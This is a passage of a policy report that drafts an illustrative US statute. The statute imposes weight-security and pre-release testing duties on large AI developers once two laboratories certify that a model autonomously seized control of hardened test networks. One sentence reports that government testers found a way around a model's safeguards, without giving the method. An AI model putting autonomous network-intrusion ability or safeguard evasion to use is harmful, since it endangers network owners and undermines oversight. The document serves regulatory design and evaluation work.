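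The statute also has to specify whom a stay protects. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the people suing complete relief, but it did not decide whether they can set aside an agency's decision for everyone. Larch might therefore win a stay only for itself, while its competitors, who rely on the same disputed test, still have to comply. A stay should cover every developer if Larch challenges the test or the certificate, but only Larch if it objects just to how one duty affects its own business.

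## A worked statute for a capability threshold

The statute below is an illustration written for this report, and no legislature is considering it. In the example, Congress passes it on 1 January 2027. Once an AI model can break into well-protected computer networks without human help, the statute would require the largest AI developers to protect their model weights and offer new models for testing. Real clauses would be longer, and a drafter could reasonably write most of them differently.

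### The duties and the event

> Sec. 1. Duties. (a) From the day this Act becomes law, a covered developer shall give either laboratory any model version it requests, with safeguards off, within 14 days. If the developer fails to do so without good reason, subsections (b) and (c) apply to that developer until a laboratory has tested the model.
>
> (b) From the day a certificate appears, a covered developer shall keep the weights of every covered model on systems that meet Schedule 2.
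>
> (c) From the 60th day after a certificate appears, a covered developer shall offer each new model to a laboratory for testing at least 30 days before releasing it.
>
> (d) The Attorney General of the United States or of any state may enforce this section.

The laboratories are NIST's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a federally funded research centre that Congress would name. A covered developer is one that spends more than $500 million a year on AI research and development. A covered model is one that has taken control of a test network at least once, or that its developer has not offered for testing. A compute threshold would be simpler, but a threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026.

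The laboratories need their test networks before the event can happen. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The Washington State Legislature's *Bill Drafting Guide* offers a standard sentence that lets an agency prepare before an act takes effect. Congress should include a similar sentence, along with money to build the networks.

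> **Sec. 2. Event.** The event occurs when the laboratories have signed two reports, each stating that the same version of a model, without human help, took administrative control of every network in the test in at least five of ten runs. The first test shall use three networks that meet Schedule 1. The other laboratory shall run the second test, on two different networks. **Schedule 1.** A test network (1) has every security update that was available 30 days before the test; (2) runs automated protection but has no live defenders; (3) has no deliberately added way in; (4) uses a cloud service to manage logins; and (5) gives the model no login details and no access to internal services at the start.

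This is harder than the test that two OpenAI models passed. Help Net Security reports that Zero Energy lacked the security updates of September 2026 and later and had no cloud login service, which AISI called unusual today. The router fault also gave the models access to internal services. AISI plans to test attacks from inside and outside the network separately, according to Mathur. Congress could count attacks that start inside, since criminals often first get in by tricking an employee. But models can probably carry out such attacks already, so Congress might as well write a starting date into the law.

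The passing score protects developers against a lucky result. If a model's true success rate is 80 percent on every network and the runs are independent, it will pass both tests about 97 percent of the time. A model with a 50 percent success rate will pass about 9 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent rate almost never will. The score may be too high, because an attacker can keep trying. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, an attacker whose model succeeded once in ten attempts would spend about $1,700 per break-in.

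Congress could instead describe the ability in general words. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act, which Fist and colleagues quote, covers certain models that have shown they can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Congress could also tie the law to an event outside a test. As an illustration, the full report from the Institute for Progress (IFP) describes an AI system that develops an efficient method of breaking a widely used encryption system. Both kinds of clause go out of date more slowly than a test, and a developer cannot train a model to avoid them. But a general clause leaves the official to decide what "materially" means, and a law tied to a real attack method takes effect only after the dangerous discovery.

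### The test and the people who judge it

> Sec. 3. Test protocol. (a) Each run shall allow the model at least 100 million tokens. A person shall read the record of every successful run before the laboratory counts it.
>
> (b) The laboratories may raise the token limit or replace a network on 30 days' public notice. A replacement shall be as hard as the old network for a reference model that the laboratories keep for this purpose.
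>
> (c) Only Congress may change the number of networks or the passing score.

The token limit can rise because newer models make better use of large numbers of tokens. AISI, working with the security company Irregular, found that recent models could benefit from 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers usually allow. Networks need replacing because their details may leak into training data. OpenAI had a similar worry about old software vulnerabilities, so it built a new test for GPT-6 Astra using vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

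Fixing the whole test in the statute would be safer under the nondelegation doctrine and would prevent officials from changing the threshold. But if the test network leaked, the test would keep producing false passes until Congress replaced the network. The reference model is a compromise because it lets the laboratories change the network without changing the test's difficulty.

> Sec. 4. Certifying official and panel. (a) The Secretary of Commerce shall decide whether the event has occurred.
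>
> (b) A panel of seven experts with no financial interest in any developer shall publish an opinion on the two reports within 10 days after replies close.
>
> (c) The Secretary shall answer the panel's objections in writing. If the panel publishes nothing, the Secretary shall decide without it.

Congress could let the panel certify the event, which would weaken the president's influence. But the panel's members would then have to be properly appointed as officers, and a divided panel could keep the law from taking effect. Hanaman (2009), in *Drafter's Note*, warned that opponents could challenge a Wisconsin bill as an improper delegation because it would take effect only when a private body gave notice, and that the body could block the law by withholding notice. Under the clause in this section, the panel's silence has no effect.

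> Sec. 5. Standard of proof. (a) The Secretary shall certify the event if the two reports are more likely than not to be correct, and shall not consider whether the duties in section 1 are desirable.
>
> (b) Once a laboratory reports that a model has passed the first test, the developer shall not publish or transfer the model's weights until the model fails the second test or the Secretary decides.

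The second test already makes a chance error unlikely, so requiring "clear and convincing" evidence would mostly give a reluctant secretary another reason to refuse. There is still a good argument for that standard, because one mistake would impose duties on a whole industry. Subsection (b) accepts weaker evidence because it binds one developer for a short time and prevents something irreversible. It would barely affect a company that keeps its weights private, but it could delay the launch of an open model by two months.

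> Sec. 6. Right to reply. The developer of the tested model may send an observer to the second test. The developer shall receive both reports and the record of every run on the day a laboratory signs the second report. The laboratories shall publish the reports that day, without confidential material. Anyone may reply in writing within 15 days.

A formal hearing would let the developer question the testers under oath, which might reveal something missing from the records, such as a password that a tester typed in. But a hearing would take months, and an observer has a fair chance of noticing the same thing during the test. The law would also bind other developers, but their right under this clause is weaker because they see only the public version of the reports.

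### From certificate to court

> Sec. 7. Publication. (a) The Secretary shall publish the certificate on the day of signing and send it to both houses of Congress and the office that publishes the United States Code.
>
> (b) The certificate shall identify the model version, describe the tests and results, and give the date on which each duty starts.
>
> (c) Attack methods, network designs and trade secrets may go in a confidential annex, which the panel and the reviewing court may read.

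The list of recipients follows Washington's guide. For a section that depends on an uncertain event, the Washington State Legislature suggests requiring the department to notify the affected parties, both houses and the code reviser of the effective date.

A Colorado law, in CounselStack's *Colorado Statutes*, fixes that date differently. Part of it takes effect when a thirty-fifth state joins an agreement between states. An official reports the date to the revisor, and if the notice gives no date, that part takes effect on the date of the notice. This default is useful, but tying the start to the thirty-fifth state's joining means the law can take effect before anyone has sent the notice. Developers could then break an AI law without knowing that it had taken effect, so the illustrative statute counts from publication.

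Publishing everything would let any laboratory check the result, but it would also give criminals a working attack and let developers train their models on the test networks.

> Sec. 8. Deadline. (a) The second laboratory shall report within 20 days after the first. If it does not, the first laboratory shall run the second test itself within 20 more days.
>
> (b) The Secretary shall certify or refuse within 40 days after the second report. A refusal shall identify an error that probably changed the result, and the laboratories shall then correct the error and repeat the test.
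>
> (c) If the Secretary does neither, the laboratories shall publish their reports the next day. The reports then have the effect of a certificate and count as the Secretary's final action.
>
> (d) A certificate is void if the Secretary signs it before the second report exists or before the time for replies and the panel's opinion has ended.

Subsection (d) would have caught North Dakota's 2022 mistake. Some legislators may dislike subsection (c), because duties for a whole industry should arguably never depend on an official's silence. They could instead set a deadline and let the courts enforce it, but developers would have the clearest right to sue, and they benefit from the delay.

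The deadlines start only when a laboratory has tested a model, and laboratories can be slow. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its limited capacity may delay some measurements and that it may skip some models. If there are too few testers, the law could start very late even with a strict timetable for the secretary.

> Sec. 9. Backstop. From 1 July 2028, section 1(b) and (c) apply whether or not a certificate is in force.

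The opposite rule would make the law lapse if no certificate had taken effect by that date. This fits the purpose of a capability threshold, which is to impose no duties until the ability exists, and returns the question to Congress. It would suit a law that banned the release of certain models. But the duties here are fairly light, and forecasts have tended to underestimate what AI can do. Engadget reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer".

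The backstop also limits how much sooner the trigger can bring the duties into force. If the laboratories need five months to build the networks and a month for the first test, their first report will come around 1 July 2027. All the duties would then bind by the end of October, eight months before the backstop. Legislators who think eight months is too little to justify the procedure should write an ordinary start date in 2027.

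> Sec. 10. Court review. A person may challenge a certificate only in the United States Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, within 60 days after publication. The court shall rule within 120 days after the challenge. This section does not limit a later claim that a duty is unconstitutional as applied to a particular developer, or any defence to a criminal charge.

Without this clause, developers could start in a district court. District judges can hear witnesses, which appeals courts normally do not, and in Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department the district judge examined the facts more closely than the appeals court did. The clause gives up these advantages in exchange for a single ruling that applies to everyone. Congress can do little if the judges miss their deadline, so the statute keeps the duties in force until they rule.

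> Sec. 11. Stays. (a) A challenge does not suspend a certificate.
>
> (b) A developer may ask the court for a stay within 20 days after publication, and must justify it. The court shall decide within 30 days after the request.
>
> (c) A stay based on a fault in the test or the certificate covers every developer. Any other stay covers only the developer that asked for it.

Automatic suspension would protect developers from losses they could probably never recover from the government, such as sales lost during the 30 days before a release. But it would reward weak lawsuits, because even a losing case would delay the duties while it was pending. Anthropic's expedited case in Washington took 200 days, longer than the whole process from first test result to binding duties under this statute.

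> Sec. 12. Withdrawal and renewal. (a) The Secretary shall withdraw a certificate if the laboratories report that the evidence for it was false. Any developer may request withdrawal at any time, and may go to the court named in section 10 if the Secretary refuses. Withdrawal cancels penalties for breaches of section 1(b) and (c) under that certificate. (b) Schedule 1 expires on 1 January 2030. From then until Congress enacts a new schedule, every model of a covered developer is a covered model. Six months before Schedule 1 expires, the laboratories shall report on whether its networks still resemble those in use.

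The simplest alternative is to make the whole Act expire. The Arizona Legislative Council's *Arizona Legislative Bill Drafting Manual 2025-2026* advises drafters to give a temporary law a specific end date whenever possible, because a law that only looks temporary stays in force until the legislature ends it. Full expiry would force supporters to show that the duties are still useful, but it would also let opponents end the law by blocking a vote to renew it.

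Subsection (b) gives developers a reason to want a new schedule, since without one they have to secure even their harmless models. The states covered by the Voting Rights Act's formula had no similar reason to want a new formula.

### From test result to binding duties

The table sets out the statute's timetable next to a 45-day version. Day 0 is the day a laboratory signs the first report.

| Step | 120-day version | 45-day version |
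|---|---|---|
| First report; tested developer may not release the weights | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Second report; both become public | Day 20 | Day 10 |
| Replies close | Day 35 | Day 17 |
| Panel publishes its opinion | Day 45 | No panel |
| Secretary decides; every covered developer must secure its weights | Day 60 | Day 20 |
| Last day to ask for a stay | Day 80 | Day 30 |
| Court decides whether to grant a stay | Day 110 | Day 44 |
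| Testing duty binds | Day 120 | Day 45 |

Estimates of how much models improve in 120 days are uncertain. Fist and colleagues write that AI's cybersecurity abilities double every five months. This figure probably comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which gives a similar one. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, down from the eight months it had estimated in November 2025.

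The doubling time applies to the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare old and new models. When any single model was left out, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus worked with ten security professionals and used a 50 percent success rate.

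If ability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. A period of 120 days is 3.9 months, and 45 days is 1.5 months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 45 days | Growth in 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.1-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus Research) | 1.2-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 5 months (Fist and colleagues) | 1.2-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
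| 3 months (assumed) | 1.4-fold | 2.5-fold |

The last row is there because the February estimate is probably out of date. AISI later tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both did much better than the trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend. The two models completed nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the tests could no longer measure them well. The Straits Times reports that in December AISI called progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that it would slow.

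Success on a test also does not rise in step with task length. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run of Zero Energy, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, passed every run it completed. A model could narrowly fail in January and its successor could pass easily in April.

Openly available models also matter for the timetable. According to The Decoder, AISI found in July 2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. A 120-day process would use up nearly all of a four-month gap, so by the time the testing duty takes effect, anyone may be able to download a model about as good at hacking as the one that triggered the law. Protecting the original model's weights would then achieve little, though the duties would still cover the stronger models that followed it.

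The 45-day version would leave a smaller gap between certified and current ability, but it would drop the panel and halve the time for the second test. Developers would have seven days to reply instead of 15, and judges would have two weeks to decide on a stay. These steps are the most likely to catch a mistake like Zero Energy's router fault. Companies would also have 25 days instead of 60 to prepare for the testing duty.

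On balance, the 120-day version is better for this statute because the most urgent protections take effect before day 120. The tested developer has to keep its weights private from day 0, and every covered developer has to secure its weights from day 60. A legislature that wanted to go faster could start the security duty for every covered developer on day 20, when the second test has confirmed the first, without changing the rest of the timetable. The 45-day version makes more sense if the law contains only duties that cost little to comply with and that a court could easily reverse.

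### Four cases

Suppose that the first laboratory's three networks share a faulty router setting, and a model takes control of each of them in nine runs out of ten. The second laboratory built its networks separately, without the fault, and the model succeeds there once in twenty runs. The first laboratory's pass is a false positive, and because it is the only pass reported, the secretary has nothing to certify under the event clause. The tested developer's release of its weights has been delayed by at most 20 days. If both laboratories had copied the faulty setting, the developer's observer or the panel might have noticed. If nobody noticed until a year later, the withdrawal clause would apply. From 1 July 2028, however, section 9 would keep the duties in force even without the certificate.

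In the second case both laboratories report a pass, and the secretary, who opposes the law, does nothing. Under the deadline clause, the reports take effect the day after the secretary's 40 days run out, and nobody has to sue. The drug importation law had no such deadline, and health secretaries left it dormant for almost 17 years.

A more determined secretary could invent an error in the test and refuse to certify the result. The laboratories would have to repeat the test, and the secretary could refuse again, but only until the backstop date. The White House could also order the NIST centre not to test anything, but the other laboratory could then run both tests itself. If the federal government declined to enforce the duties, as it did with the TikTok ban, state attorneys general could enforce them.

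In the third case, a laboratory asks Larch, the hypothetical developer, for its newest model, and Larch sends a checkpoint from four months earlier. Under the access rule in section 1(a), the security and testing duties apply to Larch after 14 days and last until a laboratory has tested the right version. Larch's competitors have no such duties, because the event clause still requires two reports about an actual model.

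Even a developer that cooperates with testers may not give them enough time with the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI needed six hours to find a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly check the final configuration. This missing check would not affect a certificate under this statute, because the laboratories test with safeguards off, but it would matter a great deal under a law whose trigger depended on how well the safeguards worked.

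In the last case, it is early 2029 and every new model takes control of every test network. METR had a similar problem with its tests in 2026. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, but the plausible range ran from 8.5 to 55 hours.

The original activation was still correct, but the test can no longer separate dangerous models from ordinary ones. The laboratories cannot fix this themselves, because the protocol clause lets them replace a network only with an equally hard one. Under the renewal clause, the laboratories report in July 2029 that the networks are out of date, and Congress has six months to write a new schedule before the duties apply to every model a covered developer has.

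### A checklist for judging a bill

1. Would two honest officials, one eager to regulate AI and one opposed, have to reach the same finding from the same evidence?
2. Which document proves that the event has happened, who signs it, and which version of the test does it rely on?
3. Has an existing model already met the condition? If so, why does the bill not simply set a date?
4. Has anyone built the test, and does the bill pay for it?
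5. Can testers examine models before the main duties begin, and what happens to a developer that refuses?
6. Does a second laboratory have to confirm the result with different tasks?
7. What happens if the official does nothing? Ask the same about the expert panel and each laboratory.
8. Does the bill set out the duties in full, or does it leave the official to invent them after certifying?
9. Can anyone enforce the duties if the federal government will not?
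10. How many days separate the test result from the first binding duty, and how much could models improve in that time?
11. Can a developer release the dangerous model during those days?
12. Can a company challenge the certificate without first breaking the law, and does its time to sue start at publication?
13. Does a lawsuit suspend the duties, and for whom?
14. Who can withdraw the certificate if the evidence was false, and what happens to penalties for breaking the law in the meantime?
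15. When does the threshold expire, and who is worse off if the legislature fails to replace it?
16. Would the bill still be a good law if it started on its backstop date and no official ever certified anything?
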